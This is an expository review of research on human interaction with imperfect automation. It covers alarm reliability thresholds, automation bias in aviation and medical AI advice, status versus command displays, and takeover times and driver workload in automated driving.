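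In a meta-analysis of earlier experiments in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that people complied with alarms without checking more often when a larger share of them were true, and relied on silences without checking more often when a larger share of them were correct. In Schuler's own experiment, with 25 people in each of five conditions, participants adjusted the two behaviours separately as they learned from feedback on each trial. Meyer's distinction is therefore a good guide to how people respond to alarms, although false alarms probably also reduce reliance somewhat, at least when they are very frequent.

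### How reliable an alert has to be

An unreliable alert can be worse than none, because it interrupts other work and the operator may follow it when it is wrong. In 2007 Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to improve performance. They defined reliability as the share of all cases, with and without an event, in which the automation is right. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid, and scored each by whether the aid made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero, where the aid neither helps nor harms, at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

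In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis for the FAA with a better method, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work and added three that the first analysis had not included, leaving 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their estimate of 65% was close to the original, but its interval was much wider, from 39% to 72%.

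Even this interval may give too much confidence in the estimate. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from the aid, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. As Rein and colleagues point out, the other ten studies alone would give no crossing point. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, later tested aids at three levels of reliability. Aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's performance, though by less than they could have, while an aid that was 60% reliable did not help. These results fit a crossing point somewhere around 60% or 70%, but they don't show that the 60% reliable aid did harm. Outside this group of experiments, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, report that bad AI predictions tend to make experts in several fields perform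 worse.

A single reliability figure is also a poor guide when events are rare. The alarm in the table is right in 95% of periods, well above either estimate, but 98% of its alarms are false. Disconnecting it would raise its reliability to 99.9%, because no event occurs in 999 of every 1,000 periods.

The FAA ran into this difficulty with Conflict Probe, which predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close together. The predictions already appeared on a second screen, and the FAA wanted to show them on the radar controller's screen too, but controllers generally thought the system gave too many false alerts. To measure its accuracy, engineers took recorded flights and shifted their timing to create conflicts, because controllers resolve most conflicts in real traffic before they happen. The engineers then had to decide which of the many pairs of aircraft that never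 came into conflict should count as correct rejections. Rein and colleagues found that the system's reliability was above the top of their interval (72%) if they counted all the correct rejections in the data, and below the bottom (39%) if they counted none. Because the result for the same software depended so much on this choice, the FAA could not use the 65% estimate to decide whether to put the alerts on the radar controller's screen.

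Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relation between how much an aid helped and the share of its alarms that were true, although that share would seem a better measure because it describes what the operator experiences. The studies differed in too many other ways, such as the task and whether people had a second task to do. A designer therefore has to test a new alert with its intended operators, at a realistic rate of events. Most laboratory experiments have far more events than a control room, because participants would otherwise see too few to measure.

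### Highlighting and filtering

Highlighting and filtering make the same kinds of error as alarms, but a miss is harder to catch with filtering than with highlighting. If a radar display fails to highlight a ship on a collision course, the officer may still notice the ship on the screen. If the display wrongly classes the ship as harmless and filters it out, the ship doesn't appear on the screen at all. Filtering therefore requires complete reliance unless the operator can turn the filter off.

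The estimates of 65% and 70% do not apply to filters of this kind, because both analyses included only studies in which people could see all the raw data they needed, with or without the aid. When a filter hides data, operators cannot catch what it misses, so it probably needs to be much more reliable than an alarm that leaves the data visible.

People may still not look at the rest of the data when some of it is highlighted. In one visual search experiment, people wore a head-mounted display that gave them cues about a target. An arrow or a small map showing the target's location helped them search faster and more accurately than an icon showing what it looked like. But the cues were occasionally wrong, and then people were more likely to follow the most effective cue without examining the images carefully, so they could miss a visible target elsewhere. This is an example of automation bias,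 which means following wrong automated advice or missing a problem because the automation did not report it.

So a highlight that people find very useful can in practice hide data almost as a filter does. Highlighting still has the advantage that an operator who has reason to doubt it can look elsewhere immediately. A filter can offer some of this too. Most mail programs move suspected spam to a separate folder instead of deleting it, so a person expecting a message can search for it there. This works less well for a ship's officer, who may not know there is anything to search for.

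### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does and how common the event is. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of an event is above 1%. At exactly 1%, staying silent carries a 1% chance of 99 units of harm, and sounding carries a 99% chance of 1 unit, so the expected harm is equal.

The base rate determines how much evidence it takes to reach that 1%. If events occur in 1 of 1,000 periods, the sensor reading must be about ten times as likely during an event as in normal conditions. If they occur in 1 of 100, any reading that is more likely during an event is enough. A company that copies a threshold from a plant with frequent faults to one with rare faults will therefore get too many false alarms.

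This calculation explains why designers often accept many false alarms when a miss could kill someone. But it assumes that the harm from a false alarm stays the same, and the experiments on compliance suggest that it doesn't. Each false alarm also makes operators slower to respond to later alarms, and may eventually lead them to switch the alarm off. A designer who leaves this out will set the threshold too low. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 human factors design standard, warns that a system designed above all to avoid misses is likely to have frequent false alarms, which users may ignore.

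The standard also recommends telling users that false alarms are inevitable, particularly when the event is rare. Some evidence suggests that this helps, but the effect seems small. In Schuler's research, people who were told how likely the automation was to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who had to learn it from experience.

One fault can also set off a series of alarms, as when a failed pump causes low pressure and then high temperature. Improving each alarm's threshold does little to prevent this. The FAA recommends that warning systems identify the first alarm in a series, which can help the operator find the cause.

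### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm reduces the evidence to "yes" or "no". A likelihood alarm has several grades, such as "danger", "warning" and silence, which show how strong the evidence is. The operator can then respond to "danger" at once and leave "warning" until a quieter moment. In effect, the operator helps set the threshold, which makes sense because the operator often knows how busy things are and how disruptive an interruption would be.

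The experimental evidence for graded alerts is weaker than the argument for them. Wickens and Colcombe describe an earlier experiment in which graded alerts made people more accurate in a visual search, but their student pilots did no better overall with three grades than with two. In the first of their own experiments, pilots responded faster with the graded alert when the tracking task was easy, but slower when it was hard. This is a bad pattern for a cockpit, because pilots most need help when they are busy. But in a 1988 experiment by Robert Sorkin and colleagues, graded alerts improved performance on the alerted task when tracking was hard.

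The grades in the cockpit experiments also added little information. In the first experiment, 30 of the 37 top-grade alerts (81%) were true, compared with 78% for the ordinary alert. In the second, the figures were 71% and 72%. Pilots had no more reason to act immediately on a top-grade alert than on an ordinary one, so these experiments did not really test whether people benefit from an alarm whose top grade is almost always right. Before building a graded alarm, a designer can check for this problem by using test data to calculate what share of alerts in each grade would be true.

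*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compares ways of presenting an AI system's advice to people who screen baggage in subway stations, including ordinary and graded alarms. The ordinary alarm classes each bag as "danger" or "safe", and the graded one adds "warning" and "possible-safe" in between. Zhou's premise is that the best format may depend on how reliable the automation is.

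### Access to the raw data

Operators often check an alarm rather than simply obeying or ignoring it. Schuler's meta-analysis found that people checked other information more often when the automation performed worse, and that their checking may be somewhat more sensitive to missed events than to false alarms. Checking an alarm that is usually false is reasonable if the operator can do it quickly. Under the FAA standard, when a decision aid uses processed data, the original data should be visible or accessible for verification. The standard also recommends making automated and non-automated cues equally prominent, so that operators look for evidence against an alarm as well as for it. Operators are less likely to look for evidence against an alarm when it appears as a flashing red message next to a small grey gauge.

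Access to raw data is more useful when operators have more time to check it. An air traffic controller warned of a conflict 20 minutes ahead can examine both flight plans before changing either aircraft's route. A driver who hears a collision warning two seconds before impact has no time to verify it, so the warning has to be right often enough for the driver to brake without checking.

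## Automation that diagnoses and recommends

After an alarm catches an operator's attention, the operator still has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. Automation can help with either task. If ice forms on an aircraft, a status display might show that the ice is on the tail, while a command display would show what to do, such as raising the nose. In the four-stage model, the status display analyses information and the command display selects an action. With either display, the pilot still flies the aircraft and can disregard what it shows.

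### Values inside a recommendation

A diagnosis eventually proves right or wrong, even if nobody can be sure of it at first. Sebok and Wickens (2017) explain in *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* that a recommendation is harder to judge because it also depends on how bad each possible outcome would be.

Suppose a doctor and a computer program agree that a patient has a 20% chance of an infection. The program's designers assumed that leaving the infection untreated does ten times as much harm as giving an unnecessary drug, so the program recommends the drug whenever the chance of infection is above about 9%. The doctor knows that this patient tolerates the drug badly and puts the ratio of harms at three to one, so she would give the drug only above 25%. She disagrees with the recommendation even though she agrees with the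 estimate. She may conclude that the program is unreliable, and its reliability is hard to measure because it depends on whose values count as correct.

The boundary between the two kinds of automation is somewhat blurry. A program that reports only "infected" or "not infected" applies a threshold that somebody chose by weighing misses against false alarms, whereas a program that reports a 20% chance of infection leaves the doctor to choose the threshold. Similarly, some statistical packages give an estimate with a confidence interval, while others recommend accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

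Recommendations can also hide assumptions about facts. Lee and Seppelt describe a flight-planning system that led pilots to very poor decisions because it treated weather forecasts as certain. Pilots looking at a forecast can ask what would happen if a storm moved, but they may not realise that a recommended route is safe only if the storm stays where it is.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can occur even when other information contradicts the automation, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. Researchers call it an error of commission when an operator follows wrong advice, and an error of omission when an operator misses a problem that the automation did not report.

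*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task. Some had only gauges, which were always right, and others also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

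An operator can come to accept wrong advice in steps. The advice often arrives before the operator has formed an opinion, and most earlier advice was right, so the operator has to decide how much to check it. Checking takes effort and competes with other work. Even when the operator checks, the advice can influence where they look and how they interpret ambiguous evidence. A pilot who has just read that there is ice on the wings may take a shaking aircraft as confirmation, although ice on the tail can also shake the controls. In an error of omission, the operator also expects the automation to be right, but it gives no warning, so the operator doesn't look for a problem.

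Skipping a check is sometimes sensible. If advice is wrong 5% of the time and each mistake causes an hour of extra work, a perfect check would save three minutes on average, so a ten-minute check isn't worth doing. The calculation changes if a mistake could kill someone, or if the operator has no good way to check. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, surveyed regional airline pilots and found that 93% of the 386 respondents relied mainly on looking for ice. They could not always see the tail, especially at night, and they would look only if they already suspected ice. The researchers sent out 6,407 questionnaires, so the respondents may not be typical, but being more vigilant would not help any pilot see a surface that is out of view.

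### Status and command displays for in-flight icing

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back) can cause a stall, in which the iced surface loses much of its lift. The two kinds of stall need nearly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who confuses them will make the stall worse. The pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls and retracting the flaps.

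Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, gave this problem to 27 pilots in three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display showing where the ice was, and one had a command display showing how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tailplane ice and four had none. The displays were correct 70% of the time. The researchers also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

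Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate and did harm when they were inaccurate. Bragg and colleagues give stall rates for the two displays together. Pilots stalled 30% of the time with no aid, 18% with accurate information, and 89% with inaccurate information.

If these rates applied to every approach, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall on about 39% of them (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), more than with no aid. The aid would need to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid. This is well above the 65% to 70% that researchers have estimated for alerts, probably because a wrong alert often only wastes the operator's time, while wrong information about ice can lead the pilot to do the opposite of the correct recovery. The 83% figure is rough because it assumes that the approaches with wrong information were otherwise no harder than the rest, and it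 combines two displays that did not perform equally.

Wrong information was especially harmful when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Their result supports that preference, but status displays still carry a risk, since pilots with a wrong status display did worse than pilots with none. Nine pilots per group is too few to estimate how large the difference between the displays would be in service.

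Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, drew a more qualified conclusion from the same experiment. They thought a command display might be better for an urgent problem, such as a stall, even if it is sometimes wrong, and a status display might be better when a wrong action would have severe consequences or the pilot has more time. For a stall close to the ground, this advice supports both displays, because the problem is urgent and a wrong recovery can be fatal. A designer would then have to compare how often the command is wrong with how often pilots given only status information choose the wrong action in the time available.

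### Information aids and decision aids in a targeting task

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) reviews similar experiments on military tasks. Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify and engage targets in a simulated air-defence task. Imperfect automation harmed their performance more when it recommended an identification than when it only gave them information about the target.

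Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published a more detailed experiment in 2007. Participants looked at a map of a battlefield, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. The experiment compared one information aid with three decision aids:

| Aid | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them |
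| Low-level decision | All possible pairings, in order of priority |
| Medium-level decision | The three best pairings |
| High-level decision | The single best pairing |

The automation was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. When it was right, it made participants' choices more accurate. The decision aids improved accuracy more than the information aid did, and the aid that named a single pairing improved it most. Correct decision aids also made participants significantly faster, which matters to an army trying to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. When the automation was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid.

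Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to who judges how good each option is. People using an information aid still judge this for themselves, so wrong information affects them less. People using a decision aid may stop looking for options beyond those on the screen, and the aid may hide the raw data. Hidden options can't be the whole explanation, though, because the low-level decision aid listed every pairing and still misled people when the order was wrong.

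This result also weakens the case for a moderate level of decision automation in high-risk work, which Parasuraman and colleagues recommend on the basis of the experiment because it leaves the operator room to contribute. Lowering the level from one recommendation to a full ranked list did not prevent the drop in accuracy. The experiment better supports removing the ranking altogether, although decisions would be slower. A 2014 meta-analysis found a similar boundary between automation that supports analysis and automation that supports the choice of action.

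The drop was larger when the automation was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Participants had more reason to trust the better aid and less practice in catching its mistakes. Improving an aid will therefore reduce the harm by a smaller proportion than it reduces the error rate. The worse aid still isn't preferable, because it gave twice as many wrong recommendations.

Information aids can cause similar trouble when people depend on them to find the problem. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but did significantly worse when the automation was imperfect. Working with the imperfect version made them more confident that they could do without it, so they had some sense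 of its limits, but this did not protect their performance.

### When AI advice is wrong

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI generally did better than people alone. But the combination did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Adding a person to an AI system that already outperformed them tended to lower performance. These averages do not show what people do when the AI is wrong.

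In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers gave one group sound advice throughout and planted errors in the other group's advice on three cases. The group with sound advice scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other scored about 73%. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included checking its output, so general training of this kind did not prevent the faulty advice from lowering their scores. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the training.

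*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct first estimate after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

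These results probably differ partly because the researchers measured harm differently. Rosbach and colleagues had experts answer before they saw the advice, and counted harm only when an expert then gave up a correct answer. An operator who sees the advice first may never reach the correct answer, and counting reversals would miss this case.

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but only partly. In an earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were both correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and the very experienced about 46%. The experiment did not compare these results with unaided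 reading, so the drop in accuracy does not measure exactly how many errors the suggestions caused. Still, the large gap between the groups suggests that the people who most need advice are the least able to reject it when it is wrong.

### Designs that keep the operator's judgement

Giving operators only status information, without a recommendation, reduced the errors they made when the automation was wrong in both the icing and targeting experiments. Other designs keep the recommendation but change when the operator sees it or what information appears with it.

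A critiquing system lets the operator do the task and comments only when it detects a likely mistake. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested one with laboratory staff who identify antibodies in blood before a transfusion (*Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, 1999). The program followed their steps and interrupted when a step looked wrong or when they had left out a standard check. Staff who received the critiques made fewer wrong identifications than staff who did not, including on a case that the program's knowledge did not fully cover. The staff still did the whole task themselves, which may help preserve their diagnostic skill.

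But a critiquing system, like an alarm, gives many false warnings when errors are rare. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 5% of cases, and the system flags 80% of her wrong diagnoses and 5% of her right ones. In 1,000 cases, it will flag 40 wrong diagnoses and about 48 right ones. The better the doctor is, the larger the share of false warnings, and she may start to dismiss them all. Critiquing also requires that the operator have time to make a judgement and then revise it, which a pilot in a stall does not have.

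A simpler design asks the operator for a judgement before showing the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants, who were not experts, chose changes to meals with help from a simulated AI. They accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were just shown the advice and an explanation, but they still accepted some. The designs that helped most were the ones they liked least, which is a practical problem for a company that wants customers to keep using its product.

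The same method made experts more independent of the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A hospital should therefore expect this design to reduce errors only if the AI's wrong advice currently causes more harm than doctors would cause by rejecting some of its good advice.

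Whether clinicians see the advice before or after giving their own analysis may matter little when the advice is mostly good. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 85%, those who gave their own analysis first scored about 82%, and those with conventional reference sources scored about 75%. The difference between the two orders was too small to establish that either was better. The experiment did not focus on wrong advice, so it doesn't settle which order better protects against it.

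The medical evidence on whether explanations help operators see why advice is wrong is discouraging. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians short case descriptions with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When an image also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction, the loss was 9.1 points, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Some highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease, which should have been a warning, but most clinicians did not benefit from it.

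In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation with 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. A local explanation marked the relevant area on the patient's image, and a global one showed similar images from earlier cases. When the AI was correct, physicians diagnosed correctly about 93% of the time with local explanations and 85% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, they diagnosed correctly about 24% of the time with local explanations and 26% with global ones. Local explanations made physicians more likely to accept correct advice, but most physicians failed to reject wrong advice with either kind.

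Explanations can reduce errors if they make advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this by having people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that sometimes chose the wrong exit. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer quick to verify, people followed wrong advice less often. The explanation did not help when checking it took as much work as solving the maze. People can see at a glance whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall. A coloured patch on an X-ray is harder to check because it only shows the doctor where to look, and she still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia.

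## Automation that controls while a person watches

An autopilot, a car that steers itself and a controller that holds a chemical reactor at a set temperature all act without the operator. The automation repeatedly measures the result, compares it with a target and corrects any difference until the operator switches it off or it reaches a limit. Unlike a wrong recommendation on a command display, which does no harm until the pilot follows it, a wrong control action takes effect unless somebody stops it. The operator therefore has to decide when to use the automation and notice when it has stopped doing the job.

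### How operators go out of the loop

Controlling something by hand forces a person to look at it. According to research cited in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), drivers who steer have to look at the road and correct their steering at least every three seconds. Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to do this because they still steer. If the car also steers itself, drivers can keep looking that often but no longer have to, because the car doesn't drift out of its lane when they look away for longer.

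Looking less often delays the discovery of a fault. If a driver checks the road at regular intervals and a fault can begin at any moment, the fault goes unseen for half an interval on average. That is 1.5 seconds if he looks every 3 seconds, and 5 seconds if he looks every 10. These averages assume he recognises the fault at the first look, which is optimistic.

Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. When a tyre slowly loses air, the car pulls to one side, and a driver who is steering feels the pull grow. A lane-keeping system steers against the pull and keeps the car in the middle of the lane until the pull becomes too strong. The driver, who has not felt the change, then has to take over a car that handles badly.

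An operator's expectations can also become outdated during long periods of monitoring. Someone who no longer knows what the process should do next can look at a wrong value without finding it odd. Lee and Seppelt report that operators with a lot of experience and good mental models detect disturbances faster than others. Operators' minds may also wander. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) summarises a simulator study in which 18 airline pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 21% of the time when it went as planned, and 7% when it didn't.

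Researchers use "out of the loop" in slightly different ways. In 2019, Natasha Merat and colleagues classified a driver who steers and monitors as in the loop, one who only monitors as on the loop, and one who does neither as out of the loop. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) adopts this distinction. The distinction is easy to apply because it depends on what the driver is doing, but a driver on the loop can see all the traffic and still lose track of what it means.

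Better automation makes this worse in one respect. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), Endsley calls it the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. Her figures for self-driving test cars in California in 2017 show how much practice could differ. Mercedes-Benz cars covered 4.5 miles per disengagement, an occasion when the automation stopped driving or the test driver took over. Google's cars covered 5,596. Over 12,000 miles a year, a driver would take over about seven times a day in the Mercedes and about twice a year in the Google car. He would probably watch the Mercedes closely, because it would keep reminding him to. Yet human drivers in the United States averaged about 490,000 miles per crash, so even two takeovers a year could matter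 a great deal. (The comparison is loose, since most disengagements would not have ended in a crash.)

### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system. They compared five levels of automation: unaided decisions, suggestions, consent, veto and full automation. The expert system then failed, and they measured how long participants took to make decisions without it.

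Participants with lower situation awareness under automation also made decisions more slowly after it failed. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept before the failure. The loss affected their understanding of the situation more than their perception of basic facts, so Endsley and Kiris attributed it to a shift from active to passive processing. If participants had simply stopped watching, they should have missed the basic facts too.

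The experiment is better evidence about decisions than about steering a car or running a plant, because its participants chose between options and had no continuous process to control, and the harm it found was a delay. When Endsley and David Kaber defined their ten levels in 1999, they also reported an experiment closer to continuous control, in which 30 people did a simulated dynamic control task with automation that sometimes failed. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), automating the implementation of actions helped most while everything worked, but people recovered less well from failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Automating the choice of action went with higher situation awareness and lower workload.

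So awareness doesn't always fall as automation increases, and keeping a person manually involved in the task may matter for reasons other than awareness. The licensed nuclear operators whom Jamieson and Skraaning tested also became more aware with more automation, perhaps partly because they were experts working in a realistic control room.

### The time a takeover needs

An out-of-the-loop operator can prevent an accident only if there is enough time to notice the problem, work out what to do and do it before the process reaches a dangerous state. Suppose a cooling fault makes a reactor warm by one degree a minute, and the reactor becomes dangerous 20 degrees above its normal temperature. An operator who notices after five minutes and needs ten more to find the fault still has five minutes to fix it. A driver supervising an automated car has only seconds to notice, decide and act.

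Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). They measured the time from a takeover request, or from the event if there was no request, to the driver's first braking or steering. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in different experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the experiment, or when the request came as a sound or vibration.

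Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second), two seconds, or 67 metres, behind another. The car ahead brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, and the automation fails to respond. The car ahead stops after 69 metres, so the driver behind has 136 metres in which to stop. Braking equally hard takes 69 of those metres, which leaves 67 metres, or exactly two seconds, to react. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to react travels 90 metres before braking and hits the stationary car at about 70 km/h.

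An average takeover is therefore too slow here, although the automation was keeping a gap that many driving instructors would approve of. An attentive driver might do better than average because he sees the brake lights ahead. But he also has to realise that his own car isn't braking, and he can't tell this until it should have started. If he waits to see whether it will brake, he uses up part of his two seconds.

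Drivers also don't regain full control when they first press the pedal. In a paper on takeover requests, Schwarz cites data suggesting that, after a high level of automation, drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control and as many as 40 before the car is fully stable. At 120 km/h, the car covers 500 metres in 15 seconds and more than 1.3 kilometres in 40. These figures don't contradict Zhang's mean, because they measure different things. A driver can brake in a straight line with little understanding of the traffic, but needs a good deal to change lanes between two lorries. A designer who tests only how quickly drivers touch the controls will expect them to be ready for the lane change sooner than they are.

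### What drivers do when the car is driving

Partial driving automation (SAE Level 2) leaves the driver to supervise the system. Two reviews published more than ten years apart differ on how much work this supervision takes.

de Winter and colleagues reviewed studies of adaptive cruise control and of "highly automated driving", which in their selection meant any system that controlled both speed and steering. They put drivers' own ratings of workload on a scale from 0% to 100%. Across 32 studies, the mean was 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% with highly automated driving. In 12 studies that gave drivers a task on a screen in the car, they completed 12% more of it with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 161% more with high automation. Losing one control task made little difference, because the driver still had to look at the road to steer.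 Losing both made a large one.

A later meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi (2025), *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, covered 41 studies with 1,482 participants and included only comparisons of manual driving with Level 2. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a positive number means the measure was higher with the automation on.

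| Measure | Difference with automation on | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload, drivers' own ratings | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Looking away from the road or the driving task | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side tasks, driving simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side tasks, real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

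Workload was about the same in both modes, which seems to contradict the halving that de Winter and colleagues found. Part of the explanation is that de Winter and colleagues used only drivers' own ratings for that comparison. Vasta and Biondi's ratings were also lower with automation, but the difference could be due to chance. Another difference is that many of the earlier studies let drivers stop watching the road, while a Level 2 driver has to supervise, which takes effort. When drivers had a side task in both modes, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding (a difference of 0.58), but without one they rated the two about equally.

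Some of the workload measures are also hard to interpret. Most of the behavioural ones timed how quickly drivers responded to a light, sound or vibration that came every few seconds. Slow responses usually indicate that driving is taking up a person's attention, but they can also mean that the person is bored and drowsy. Vasta and Biondi advise against using such a test alone.

The result for glances is firmer. Drivers looked less at the road and more at the instrument panel and other places, and there was no sign that journals had left out studies with weaker results. But a medium difference in where people look doesn't measure the danger, because two half-second looks at the speedometer can count as much as one long look at a phone, and only the long look is likely to coincide with the car ahead braking.

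The side-task result is less certain than the overall figure suggests. It comes largely from three simulator samples, where drivers risk nothing by reading a message, and there were signs of publication bias. On real roads, the difference was too small to establish. The on-road average may hide a change over time. In one road study, ten drivers used partial automation for four weeks, and they handled their phones more with it on than off only in the second half of the study. In two others, drivers who had experience with such systems spent more time on side tasks than newcomers did. Experiments that give drivers an unfamiliar car for a single afternoon will miss any such change.

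Automation frees some of a driver's attention, and its effect on awareness depends on where the driver directs that attention. De Winter and colleagues found that drivers with either kind of automation could be more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if they were motivated or instructed to look for objects. Their awareness got worse when they did something else instead.

### When operators switch automation on

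John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice in the early 1990s with a simulated juice pasteurisation plant. Participants could run parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and could switch at any time. The researchers introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

Participants tended to use the automatic controllers when they rated their trust higher than their self-confidence, and to work by hand when they didn't. They also tended to stay with the mode they were already using, and some leaned towards manual control throughout. So high trust isn't enough to predict use. An expert may leave good automation off because he thinks he is better. A novice, who is the least able to take over from automation, may turn it on despite distrusting it because he trusts himself even less.

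Trust changes slowly, so operators are slow to stop using automation after a fault and slow to return after a repair. In an invented example, a driver rates his trust in a lane-keeping system at 90 out of 100 and in his own steering at 70. After each trip with the system, his trust moves a fifth of the way towards how well it performed that day. A fault then cuts its performance to 30. After one bad trip his trust is 78, still above 70, so he uses the system again. After the second it is 68, and he switches the system off. If a workshop then repairs the fault, a single good trip would raise his trust to about 73, enough for him to use the system again, but he never has that trip because he has stopped using it. A repair alone may therefore not bring an operator back. Somebody has to give him a reason to try again, or a way to watch the automation work without depending on it.

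The same arithmetic is less reassuring for the first two trips. He made them with a faulty system when he trusted it most and had the least reason to watch it.

### Driver monitoring, hands on the wheel and early requests

To keep drivers ready, carmakers' older systems check for hands on the steering wheel, usually with a sensor that detects the small forces they apply. This doesn't show where the driver is looking. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is a better check, but it needs a limit on how long the driver may look away from the road. One possible starting point is a 2013 guideline for in-car devices from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which recommends single glances of no more than two seconds and no more than 12 seconds in total for a task. At 120 km/h, a car travels 67 metres in two seconds, which is the whole gap in the example above.

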